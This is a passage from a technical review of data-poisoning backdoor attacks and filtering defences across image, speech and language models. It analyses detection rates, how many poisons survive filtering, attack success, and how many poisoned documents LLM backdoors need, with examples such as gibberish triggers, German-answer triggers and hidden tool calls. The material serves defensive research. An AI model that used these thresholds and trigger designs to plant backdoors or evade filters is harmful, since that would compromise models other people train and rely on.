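These tests favor the filter because the researchers know how many images they poisoned. They can set ε to that number and remove 1.5 times as many images, which leaves room for some mistakes without discarding much clean data. For example, if a class contains 250 poisoned images and the filter removes 375 images, including all the poisoned ones, it discards only 125 clean images.

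A defender who does not know the target class has to filter all ten, as the paper's pseudocode specifies. The filter then removes 3,750 images, including at least 3,500 clean ones, or 7% of the clean training data, and precision falls from 67% to 6.7%. With 500 poisoned images, the filter removes 7,500 images, including at least 7,000 clean ones, or 14%.

The next table shows what happens when 250 images are poisoned but the defender assumes a different number. These are the best possible results, because we assume that the filter ranks every poisoned image first.

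| Assumed number | Removed from each class | Poisons left | Clean images removed from all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 100 | 1,350 (2.7%) |
| 250 | 375 | 0 | 3,500 (7.0%) |
| 500 | 750 | 0 | 7,250 (14.5%) |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 14,750 (29.5%) |

Even with a perfect ranking, the filter leaves some poisoned images behind if the assumed number of them is less than two thirds of the true number. If the estimate is too high, the filter discards more clean data than necessary. Assuming 250 poisoned images when there are none removes 3,750 clean ones. The results in the first table suggest that CIFAR-10 can lose this much data with little effect on accuracy, if the experiments followed the pseudocode. But a dataset with a class of only 300 images would lose that whole class, because the filter removes 375 images from every class.

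The right cut-off also depends on the attack. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested the filter on code-completion models and found that removing 2% of the training data caught at least half of the poison in all but one attack. For the remaining attack, the filter had to remove 60% of the data to catch 80% of the poison.

Knowing the poison rate can also help a defender choose other settings. Le and colleagues scored examples along several directions of variation instead of one. Fifteen or more directions generally worked best when 1% of the data was poisoned, and three or fewer when 5% was. The usual setting of ten directions was not the best in six of their nine attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, their measure of attack success was 100% with the usual setting and 4.29% with the best one. They found the best setting by testing 28 combinations against a known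 attack, so a real defender could not choose it this way.

Tran and colleagues chose a layer of the network in a similar way. They report results for the layer where the filter removed the most poison on average, and finding that layer also requires knowing which images are poisoned.

### Results with other classes, networks and attacks

The filter can fail even when the number of poisons is estimated correctly. Hayase and colleagues tested one-pixel attacks with 500 poisons on ten pairs of classes, and removed 750 images from the target class each time. After retraining, ASR was below 5% for four pairs and above 90% for three. The filter left between 9 and 305 poisons, while Tran and colleagues, who used the same kind of network and planted the same number of poisons, never had more than seven left. The triggers and class pairs differed, but the papers do not establish what caused the discrepancy.

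Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tested the filter under even more favourable conditions, supplying the target class and removing 1,000 images, nearly twice the number of poisons. They tested 18 attacks with a wide network and a narrow one with fewer features. After retraining, ASR was below 5% in 12 of the 18 attacks with the wide network, but in only three with the narrow one. In one attack with a faint chessboard trigger, the filter caught 98.2% of the poison with the wide network, and the final ASR was 1.7%. With the narrow network, it caught 29.6%, and the final ASR was 94.8%. The paper promotes a rival filter, though its assumptions favoured spectral signatures.

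Some attacks also avoid the signal the filter relies on. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the filter was given the target class and flagged 135 images, but for most class pairs it found none of the 100 poisoned images. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The poisoned images had features close to those of clean images in the target class, so they probably lay near the middle of the main direction of variation and got low scores. The filter also fails on speech data, as the next section describes, which is one reason later detectors use other signs of a backdoor.

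## A speech-command classifier: how many missed poisons keep an attack working

One of the CIFAR-10 attacks in the previous section failed after a filter removed 77% of the poison, leaving 57 poisoned images. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on speech data that worked almost perfectly after a filter removed 70% of the poison. The two detection rates are similar, but the speech filter left about 1,600 poisoned recordings.

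The model recognises spoken commands, and its training set had 85,511 recordings. For the main attack, the researchers took 10% of one class, or 5,407 recordings, added a clap to each and gave them the label of another class. The trained model gave that label to 99.75% of test recordings that came from the original class and contained the clap.

### Filtering by clusters

Their filter starts with DINO, a training method that learns features from the recordings without labels. It then groups recordings with similar features into clusters, using k-means and linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups. Within each cluster, it keeps the recordings with the most common label and discards the rest.

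A recording with a quiet clap should have features similar to those of other recordings from the source class. Most of its neighbours will have the correct label, so the filter discards it. The attacker cannot prevent this by changing the label, because the features do not depend on labels.

The filter should fail if the poisoned recordings form their own cluster, where the attacker's label is the most common. This may have happened when Thebaud and colleagues used a trigger at 50% volume instead of 10%. The filter then found only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, and the attack success rate was 99.51% after retraining.

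### A perfect filter and random removal

In the first of two control runs, a perfect filter removed all the poison and nothing else, and ASR fell to 0.25%. No filter can be expected to do much better, for the same reason that the clean network's ASR was the right target in the CIFAR-10 tests. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 408 recordings, so 0.25% was probably a single misclassified recording.

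In the second control, the researchers deleted 30% of the training set at random, and the attack success rate was still 99.51%, so removing that much data does not by itself stop the attack.

A random control is most informative when it removes as many examples as the filter does. *TraceGuard* includes such a test for BadCLIP++, an attack on models that match images to captions. Removing examples at random left ASR above 87%, while removing the same number with the filter left it at 4.2% on average.

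The perfect filter can be matched in the same way, by having it remove all the poison and then enough clean examples to reach the same total. In a single training run against BadCLIP++, ASR was 4.2% after this matched removal and 3.2% after TraceGuard, so knowing exactly which examples were poisoned would not have lowered ASR further.

Perfect removal is also a useful reference for clean accuracy. On the BadCLIP++ data, removing only the poison reduced clean accuracy from about 98% to 94.1%, while TraceGuard reduced it to 94.5%. TraceGuard's drop therefore probably didn't come from deleting clean examples by mistake. The poisoned examples had apparently helped the model with its ordinary task, and any successful filter would lose that help.

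### From percentages to poisons left

The table converts the speech results into numbers of recordings. The spectral filter is the spectral-signature method from the previous section.

| Treatment | Poison removed | Poisons left | Clean recordings removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,407 | 0 | 99.75% |
| Random removal of 30% | about 30% | about 3,800 | about 24,000 | 99.51% |
| Spectral filter | 70.27% | about 1,600 | about 34,700 | 99.51% |
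| Cluster filter | 99.72% | 15 | about 4,400 | 0.25% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |

The spectral filter found more than twice as much poison as random removal, but the attack success rate was the same because the 1,600 poisons it left were still far more than the attack needed. It also deleted 43% of the clean recordings. The cluster filter deleted only 5.5% of the clean recordings and left 15 poisons, and its attack success rate matched the perfect filter's.

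The spectral filter may have ranked the recordings much better than its result suggests. It removed about 3,800 poisons and 34,700 clean recordings, together 45% of the training set. The filter usually removes 1.5 times the assumed amount of poison, so the researchers probably assumed that 30% of the training set was poisoned.

If 5,407 recordings were 10% of the source class, that class had about 54,000 recordings, and the other classes probably had around 3,000 each. The attack would then have increased the target class to about 8,400 recordings, nearly two thirds of them poisoned. Removing 45% of that class means removing about 3,800 recordings, which is also the number of poisons the filter caught. So if the filter removed the same share of every class, almost everything it removed from the target class was poison, and it missed the other 1,600 poisons because its budget ran out.

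### Leaving a chosen number of poisons

Testing one filter gives the ASR for only one amount of residual poison. To measure how ASR changes with that amount, Thebaud and colleagues simulated filters that identified every poisoned recording but left a chosen number in. They planned to leave in 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 8,192, and to retrain the model each time. The main attack used only 5,407 poisoned recordings, so leaving in 8,192 would have required a larger attack.

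A few dozen poisons were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, while accuracy on the classification task stayed at about 94.7%. A few dozen is less than 1% of the poison in the main attack, so even a filter that catches 99% of the poisons could fail.

This test separates the strength of the attack from the quality of any particular filter. Once researchers have the curve, they can count the poisons another filter leaves and roughly estimate the ASR without retraining. But doubling the number of poisons at each step leaves wide gaps where the curve is steep. The only test between 16 and 64 poisons is at 32, so the curve shows only roughly where the attack starts to work. Finding that point more exactly would take more poison counts and repeated runs.

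The researchers did repeat one case, using ten filterings that each removed 99% of the poisoned recordings and left 54. ASR had a standard deviation of 5.80 percentage points across the ten.

### Equal detection with different attack success

That standard deviation helps make sense of a puzzling difference in ASR between two versions of the cluster filter. One version cleans every class, and the other cleans only one, on the assumption that the attacker targeted just one. The paper gives a detection rate of 99.72% for the main attack without distinguishing the two versions, so both presumably left 15 poisons. Yet ASR was 0.25% after cleaning every class and 5.15% after cleaning one.

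The 4.9-point gap between these rates could be due to variation between training runs, because each rate comes from a separately trained model. If ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5.80 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.80 × √2, or 8.2 points, which is well above the gap. This is only a rough guide, because the variation with 15 poisons may differ from the variation with 54. Sampling error in the test recordings alone is unlikely to explain the gap. On 408 recordings, the rates would be 1 and 21 successes, and the standard error of the second is about 1.1 points.

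Chance is less likely to be the whole explanation, given the paper's other attacks on the same source class. The numbers of poisons left are calculated from the detection rates.

| Trigger | Poisons left | ASR after cleaning every class | ASR after cleaning one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap (main attack) | 15 | 0.25% | 5.15% |
| Clap, different target class | 11 | 7.60% | 36.03% |
| Clap at a random point | 8 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
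| Whistle | 10 | 1.23% | 1.47% |
| Music | 75 | 20.83% | 31.62% |
| Bark | 132 | 22.06% | 25.25% |

Cleaning one class gave the higher ASR in five of the six attacks and the same ASR in the other. The gap of 28 points in the second row is also too large for a standard deviation of 5.80 to explain. Either ASR varies much more between runs in some attacks, or the clean recordings deleted from the other classes affect the backdoor. Repeated runs of both versions would help show which explanation is right.

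In the main attack, cleaning every class removed 5.50% of the clean recordings and left accuracy at 91.37%, compared with 0.26% and 94.93% for cleaning one class.

The table also shows that residual poison alone does not predict ASR across attacks. Eleven clap recordings gave an ASR of 36% with one target class, while 132 bark recordings gave 25% with another.

One result outside the table is hard to believe. In an attack on a smaller source class, the paper reports an ASR of 97.53% after cleaning one class, although the listed detection rate implies only about one poison was left. The one-class filter may have cleaned the wrong class, in which case the listed detection rate would not apply, or the reported ASR may be a misprint.

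### The same detection rate in small and large datasets

For a training set of n examples with poison rate p, a filter with detection rate D leaves

residual poison = (1 − D)pn

In the first section's example, this is 0.2 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 20. The next table keeps the poison rate at 1% and varies the dataset size. The last column gives the detection rate a filter needs to leave at most 20 poisons, which is 1 − 20/(pn).

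| Training examples | Poisons planted | Left at a detection rate of 99% | Detection rate needed to leave 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.998% |

If an attack needs about 50 poisons to work, a 99% detection rate stops it in the first two datasets but not in the others. A fixed pass mark for detection rate can therefore be high enough for one dataset size and too low for another.

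The table is based on an attacker who plants more poison in a larger dataset. If the attacker can plant only a fixed number k, then (1 − D)k poisons remain after filtering, whatever the size of the dataset. A filter that catches 90% of 250 poisons leaves 25. Dataset size still affects how many clean examples the filter removes. At a false positive rate of 1%, it removes about 100 from a set of 10,000 and about a million from a set of 100 million.

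An attacker with a fixed number of poisons seriously threatens a very large dataset only if the attack does not need more poisons as the clean data grows.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount.

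The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each combined the opening of an ordinary document with a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models, using three amounts of poison and three random seeds for each of eight combinations of model and data size.

To measure the attack, they had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. They then compared the results' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. This test therefore does not give an ASR in the usual sense.

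The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share about 22 times smaller. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have required far more than 250 documents.

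"Near-constant" is still a loose description. The researchers tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the smallest number that works could be 110 for one model and 240 for another. The models' behavior during training gives finer evidence, since models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

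Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, ASR passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where k is the number of poisons and n the number of examples:

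ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Setting ASR to 80% and solving for k gives about 32 poisons for 1,000 examples and 37 for 100,000. The actual runs needed more poisons in both cases, perhaps because the printed 0.9 is rounded; using 0.94 would give 54 and 63. With either value, a hundred times as much data raises the number of poisons needed by about 17%.

### Different attacks need different numbers

Even if one attack needs a nearly constant number of poisons, other attacks may need a different number. *SilentCall* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, in 161 runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. It counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisons succeeded, even when poisons made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisons, and near that boundary it depended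 on the random seed.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports much lower numbers, and a larger model in its tests needed fewer poisons than a smaller one.

| Attack | Poisons needed |
|---|---|
| LoRA backdoor, 7-billion-parameter model | 15 or fewer for an ASR above 90% |
| LoRA backdoor, 1.5-billion-parameter model | about 19 for 50%, 23 for above 90% |
| Clap in speech commands | a few dozen for a sharp rise |
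| German answers from GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 for above 80% |
| Gibberish after a trigger, trained from scratch | more than 100, at most 250 |
| Hidden tool calls | at least 750 for 90% |

The rows use different measures of success, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, 100 missed poisons would be harmless in some of these attacks and disastrous in others.

The number of poisons an attack needs also depends on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisons GPT-3.5-turbo needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90. In separate tests with a partly trained model, the attack also needed more poisons when each batch of training data contained more of them. The researchers suggest that a model has to learn from poison in a certain number of separate steps. A threshold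 measured with one training setup may therefore not hold for another.

### Poisons that survive a filter

None of these tests of language models shows what happens after filtering. Souly and colleagues chose how many poisoned documents to plant, left all of them in, and suggested data filtering for future research. A filter that catches 150 of 250 poisoned documents might not stop the gibberish attack, even though 100 documents were too few in their tests. Those 100 were ordinary samples of the poison, whereas the 100 left by a filter would be the ones it rated least suspicious.

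The missed poisons could be weaker or stronger than average. A document with a faint version of the trigger may escape the filter and have little effect on the model. This may also be why the attack in the first section failed even though EPIC missed most of the poison. But a well-made poison may be both hard to detect and effective.

*TraceGuard* reports a case in which the poisons its filter missed were enough to keep an attack working. The filter removed 91.33% of the poisons planted by ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on image-text models, but the attack success rate (ASR) went from 93.1% before filtering to 94.0% after it. In a separate control, deleting only the poisons the filter had detected left ASR at 79.0%, while deleting all of them reduced it to 1.55%. The missed poisons therefore accounted for nearly all of the attack's remaining success. The smallest number of poisons that fits the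 paper's percentages is 900, in which case the filter missed 78.

The control does not show whether those survivors were unusually strong. To test that, the researchers would have to keep the same number of randomly chosen poisons and compare the ASR. If the random poisons gave a much lower ASR, a curve based on random survivors, like the one for speech, would underestimate the ASR from the poisons this filter misses.

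Later training can also change how well an attack works. Souly and colleagues substantially weakened the backdoor in their German-answering models by training them on 50 to 100 examples that corrected the behaviour. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors planted during initial training could survive later training on clean data, and worked more often in larger models. A test of filtering for language models should therefore measure attack success both immediately after the poisoned stage and in the finished model.

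## Poisoned instruction tuning: detection rate, attack success and lost accuracy in one experiment

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) filtered out suspicious training examples, retrained the model and reported how much poison they had removed, how often the attack still worked and how much accuracy the model had lost. The language-model tests in the previous section, which came later, left all the poison in the training data.

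Instruction tuning is further training on examples of many tasks, which teaches a language model to follow written instructions. Some of these examples come from the public, so attackers can submit corrupted ones. Wan and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten datasets about sentiment or toxic comments, with about 500 examples from each. They spread 100 poisoned examples over five of the datasets. Each poisoned example was a negative text that contained the phrase "James Bond" but was labeled positive. The researchers chose texts that repeated the phrase and that a similar model rated as strongly negative.

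They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data and measured how often the model classified these texts as positive. This rate is the experiment's attack success rate (ASR).

### What the filter removed

To find the poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues trained the model for two epochs, computed its loss on every training example and removed the examples with the highest loss. They had to remove 6.3% of the training set to catch half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the attack success rate was 35.2% and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

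The filter removed 315 of about 5,000 training examples. Of these, 50 were poisoned and 265 were clean, a precision of about 16%. The filter's ranking caught about eight times as many poisoned examples as random removal would have, since removing 315 at random would have caught about six.

The 50 poisoned examples left after filtering made up about 1% of the remaining data. They may have been weaker than average, because the filter removed the examples that were hardest for the model to fit, and those tend to change its parameters most.

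The reduction in ASR also depends on the starting rate, which is uncertain because the paper does not give the number of epochs used for retraining. It reports an ASR of 92.8% for a model trained for ten epochs with the same model size (3 billion parameters) and the same poisons (100 mislabelled examples) as in the filtering experiment. If retraining also took ten epochs, the paper's usual number, ASR fell from 92.8% to 35.2%. If it took only two, ASR would have risen from 21.4% to 35.2%.

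Starting rates may also vary between runs. In a separate comparison of ways to choose the poison, 100 mislabelled examples gave an ASR of only about 70%, though the paper does not state the size of that model.

Wan and colleagues also tried two defences that remove no data:

| Defence | ASR | Validation accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten epochs | 92.8% | 0% |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |
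| Stop training after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Use a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping training early was better than lowering the learning rate on both measures. The choice between filtering and stopping early depends on how much accuracy a defender is willing to give up. Filtering also requires a second round of training.

### Why the checkpoint matters

The loss ranking worked well only when it came from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at the right stage of training.

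| Epochs before ranking | Data removed to catch half the poison | Examples removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | about 1,120 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | about 315 | 16% |
| 6 | 53.2% | about 2,660 | 1.9% |
| Random order | 50% | about 2,500 | 2% |

Before tuning, the model has not learned the tasks, so its loss is high on clean and poisoned examples alike. After two epochs, it has learned most of the clean examples but not the poisoned ones. If it gives a typical clean label a probability of 90% and a typical poisoned label 20%, the losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so the poisoned examples can be identified by their higher loss. By six epochs, it has learned the poisoned labels too. If both probabilities are now 99%, both losses are 0.01, and loss no longer separates the two groups.

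At that stage the ranking was slightly worse than random order. The repeated trigger phrase may have made the poison easier to fit than some ambiguous clean texts.

The paper's training curves fit this explanation, because validation accuracy rose much faster than ASR, which changed most between three and six epochs. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, and the accuracy curve doesn't show whether the model has begun to learn the poison.

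### Attack success and accuracy at every budget

Results from a single removal budget don't show whether removing another 2% of the data would have stopped the attack, or whether removing half as much would have worked as well. A fuller report would plot attack success rate and clean accuracy against the share of data removed, with a newly trained model at each point. It would also include models trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

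For a budget b, let A(b) be the ASR after retraining and C(b) the clean accuracy. The effect of choosing examples with the filter is then

reduction in ASR = A(b) after random removal − A(b) after filtering

extra accuracy lost = C(b) after random removal − C(b) after filtering

The second formula matters because removing unusual clean examples may do more harm than removing typical ones. Wan and colleagues did not test removing examples at random, so the 3.0% loss of accuracy could come from having less data or from which examples were removed.

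The full report takes 30 training runs to cover five budgets, two kinds of removal and three random seeds. The clean and unfiltered baselines used in the CIFAR-10 tests add six more. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

Removing data can also shorten training. Ten epochs on 93.7% of the examples take 6.3% fewer training steps, and Wan and colleagues' results show that less training weakens the attack. Removing the same number of examples at random controls for this if the number of epochs is the same. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead matched the length of training. Its stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents used for a language model's initial training, so the researchers trained for slightly more than one epoch to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. The drawback is that the model sees any remaining poison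 more often.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot exchanges, to compare no filtering, random removal of 50% of the data, and two classifier filters. One of the classifiers also received forecasts of how the data would change the model's behaviour. On a multiple-choice test, this filter led to the smallest increase in misalignment (unwanted behaviour) in all four models, with one tie, while random removal was the worst option in three. Having less data therefore did not in itself make those three models safer.

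### Three budgets in a preference dataset

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, came close to the fuller report with OLMo 2, an open language model. Its developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. In some pairs, which nobody had planted, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the other refused. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

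Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in three ways:

- The activation method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It takes the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless answers to 150 prompts, and looks for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differ in a similar direction.
- LESS compares gradients, and ranks a pair highly if training on it would push the parameters in the same direction as training on known harmful answers.
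- A judging model rates how toxic each answer is, and pairs rank highly if the preferred answer is much more toxic than the rejected one.

They removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs from each ranking and retrained the model each time. The table gives the share of harmful answers, which was 7.63% with no pairs removed.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed (0.8%) | 12,000 removed (3.2%) | 30,000 removed (7.9%) |
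|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Judging model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

A different method has the lowest rate at each budget. But some of the differences are small compared with the variation in the random row, which shows no consistent trend. The rates from random removal and the unfiltered model have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two training runs could easily differ by a full point. The paper's confidence intervals, mostly below half a point either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

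The activation method's 2.9-point lead over LESS at 30,000 pairs is therefore much better evidence than the 0.2-point difference at 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become less reliable for examples less similar to the target behaviour. Repeated runs would show whether the harmful rate with LESS really rises when more pairs are removed.

The researchers also tried swapping the preferred and rejected answers instead of deleting the pairs. Swapping the answers in the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations reduced the harmful rate to 1.66%, 78% below the original rate. But swapping them in 30,000 random pairs also reduced it, to 4.96%, so part of the improvement did not depend on finding the right pairs. The rate with activation ranking was 67% lower than the rate with random selection.

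Clean performance needs to be on the same chart because a model can look safe without the preference training. Before that training, OLMo 2 had a harmful rate near zero but scored only 53.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 72.5% afterwards. Filtering preserved this gain, with scores between 70.3% and 74.7%. Swapping 30,000 pairs reduced the score to between 68.2% and 69.4%, even when the pairs were chosen at random.

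Another test, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous. ASR doesn't capture this, since a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. The original model refused 6.8% of the safe requests. All nine models trained after targeted filtering refused more, at 8.4% to 10.8%, and after random removal the rate was 7.2% to 8.8%. The differences are within the margin of error for individual models, but their consistent direction suggests that filtering made the model a little too cautious.

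In their most successful intervention, Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair containing an answer from any of four language models that seemed to be major sources of the problem. The harmful rate fell to 1.17%. The four models had written the preferred answer in about 92,600 pairs, so this removed at least 24% of the data, three times the largest budget in the table. They did not compare this with removing the same amount of data at random.

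### Attack success in generated text

The ASR for generated text depends on the rule used to decide what counts as success, whereas a classifier's answer either matches the attacker's chosen label or does not.

The simplest rules check for a feature that a program can recognise, such as a name or a language. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that make a model mention a particular entity in certain tasks. With 10 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, ASR averaged 38.8% over twelve models. Spillover, the rate at which the planted behaviour appeared in tasks the attacker had not targeted, averaged 0.47%. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the entities in those tasks, so the spillover came from the poison.

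Harmfulness is harder to recognise, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge each answer. Xiao and Aranguri's judge scored answers from 0 to 100, and those above 50 counted as harmful. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) counts only answers with the maximum harmfulness score, so it can rank models differently from the average score. In one DATE-LM test, a small model averaged 1.86 with an ASR of 7.3% after one filter, and 2.01 with an ASR of 5.3% after another. Its answers were less harmful on average after the first filter, but more of them received the maximum score.

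ASR also depends on whether you count answers or prompts. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts. A harmful rate of 7.63% means about 916 harmful answers, which could come from every prompt or from as few as ten. If the attacker needs only one harmful answer, the share of prompts with at least one is more relevant than the share of harmful answers.

People also need to check the judge's labels. Xiao and Aranguri had a human annotator review 250 answers that the judge had labeled harmful and 250 that it had labeled harmless. The annotator agreed with the judge on 90.6% and disagreed on 47 answers, but the paper does not report how many disagreements were of each kind. If half were harmful answers that the judge had labeled harmless, about 9.4% of all the answers it labeled harmless would be harmful, and these would outnumber the harmful answers it caught. If all 47 were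 harmless answers that it had labeled harmful, the judge would have slightly overstated the number of harmful answers.

A report on generated text should state the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the judge and its instructions, the cut-off, and the attack success rate of a model trained on clean data. The judge should not be told which filter was used on the model's training data.

### Better detection without lower attack success

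The DATE-LM benchmark measures both the detection of unsafe training examples and the effect of retraining after filtering. Jiao and colleagues mixed 10,000 UltraChat conversations with fewer than 100 unsafe examples, in which the answer usually complies with a harmful request. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked most suspicious and retrained the model.

The detection score is AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against detection rate. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of unsafe examples, which is below 0.01 here. Rep-Sim compares the model's internal representations of training examples with those of known unsafe ones. GradSafe looks for gradient patterns typical of unsafe text, and Wildguard is a language model trained to recognise such text. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two sources of unsafe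 examples, ToxicChat and JailbreakBench.

| Training data | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat ASR | JailbreakBench AUPRC | JailbreakBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | | 40.7% | | 60.0% |
| Clean examples only | | 32.0% | | 56.0% |
| Top 30 removed by Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 29.3% | 0.980 | 74.0% |
| Top 30 removed by GradSafe | 0.347 | 30.7% | 0.802 | 70.0% |
| Top 30 removed by Wildguard | 0.560 | 27.3% | 0.989 | 58.7% |
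| Top 30 removed by LESS | 0.499 | 22.7% | 0.767 | 55.3% |

LESS had the lowest ASR in both tests, although it was the worst of the four at finding JailbreakBench examples. Jiao and colleagues take the retraining results as evidence that tracing influence is useful beyond detection. But filter quality doesn't easily explain other figures in the table.

Each filter removed 30 examples, so at least 67 of the 97 unsafe ToxicChat examples remained. Yet all four filtered models had a lower ASR than the model trained only on clean examples. In the JailbreakBench test, nearly all the examples Rep-Sim removed must have been unsafe, but ASR rose by 14 points, more than three times the 4-point difference between training with all the unsafe examples and training with none. Variation between training runs is a likely explanation, but the benchmark has no random removal or repeated training to measure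 it.

The test sets also seem small. The reported percentages are consistent with 30 prompts for each of these two sources and five answers to each prompt. The methods also used 30 reference examples to rank the training data. If the test prompts were the same as the reference examples, the filters had an advantage they would not have against new requests.

The retraining tests also used only the easier version of the benchmark. In the harder version, the clean data includes refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style. Rep-Sim's average AUPRC for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.989 on the easier version to 0.585 on the harder one, while Wildguard's hardly changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. Similarity-based methods can therefore remove the examples that teach a model to refuse.

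Some of the same researchers had included such refusals in an earlier retraining test. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) planted unsafe examples among about 41,600 conversations, then removed the 100 that each detection method ranked highest. In one test, their gradient-based method, DABUF, and the classifier Llama-Guard each removed 57 unsafe examples and missed eight or nine. After retraining, the attack success rate was 5% with DABUF, compared with 50% both with Llama-Guard and without filtering.

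The two filters may have missed different examples, and the ones Llama-Guard missed may have had more influence on the model. But ASR was 25% after a third filter, which removed only 19 unsafe examples. The test had just 20 prompts, so the three rates correspond to one, ten and five successful attacks.

DABUF also had more information. It first used Llama-Guard to select fewer than 200 suspicious examples, which people checked by hand, and then searched for training examples with similar gradients.

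*Concept Influence* (2026) combines gradients with activation directions that represent a behaviour. Hybrid methods like this need the same retraining tests.

### Choosing a budget without the answer key

Wan and colleagues found the budget at which half of the poisoned examples were removed by using the list of those examples, which a real defender would not have.

Choosing the best point on an ASR curve after seeing it also exaggerates the result. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the lowest harmful rate after random removal was 6.67%, which looks like a 13% improvement on the original 7.63%, even though random removal doesn't target harmful pairs. LESS, activations and the judging model look almost equally good at their best budgets, with rates of 3.10%, 2.86% and 3.48%, but at a fixed budget of 30,000 their rates were 5.78%, 2.86% and 3.61%.

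A defender can instead plant several known attacks in trusted data, retrain at a range of budgets and use the results to set a rule. The rule might be to choose the smallest budget that brings ASR below 5% on every practice attack. The chosen budget then has to stay fixed for a new attack. These figures are invented to show the procedure:

| Data removed | ASR, practice attack 1 | ASR, practice attack 2 | ASR, new attack | Accuracy lost, in points |
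|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 70% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 4% | 30% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 6.0 |

The rule selects a budget of 10%, so the result to report is an ASR of 20% and an accuracy loss of 2.5 points. Reporting the 3% from the last row would be misleading, because the practice attacks gave the defender no reason to remove 20% of the data.

The same applies to other settings, including the checkpoint used to rank examples by loss. A checkpoint after two epochs worked against Wan and colleagues' attack, but a model might learn another kind of poison sooner. The practice attacks should therefore vary in trigger, number of poisons and type of label. The accuracy limit should reflect how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose when there is no attack.

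A budget chosen this way is still only as reliable as the ranking it is based on. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that no filter they tried consistently stopped their attack, even when given a full description of it.

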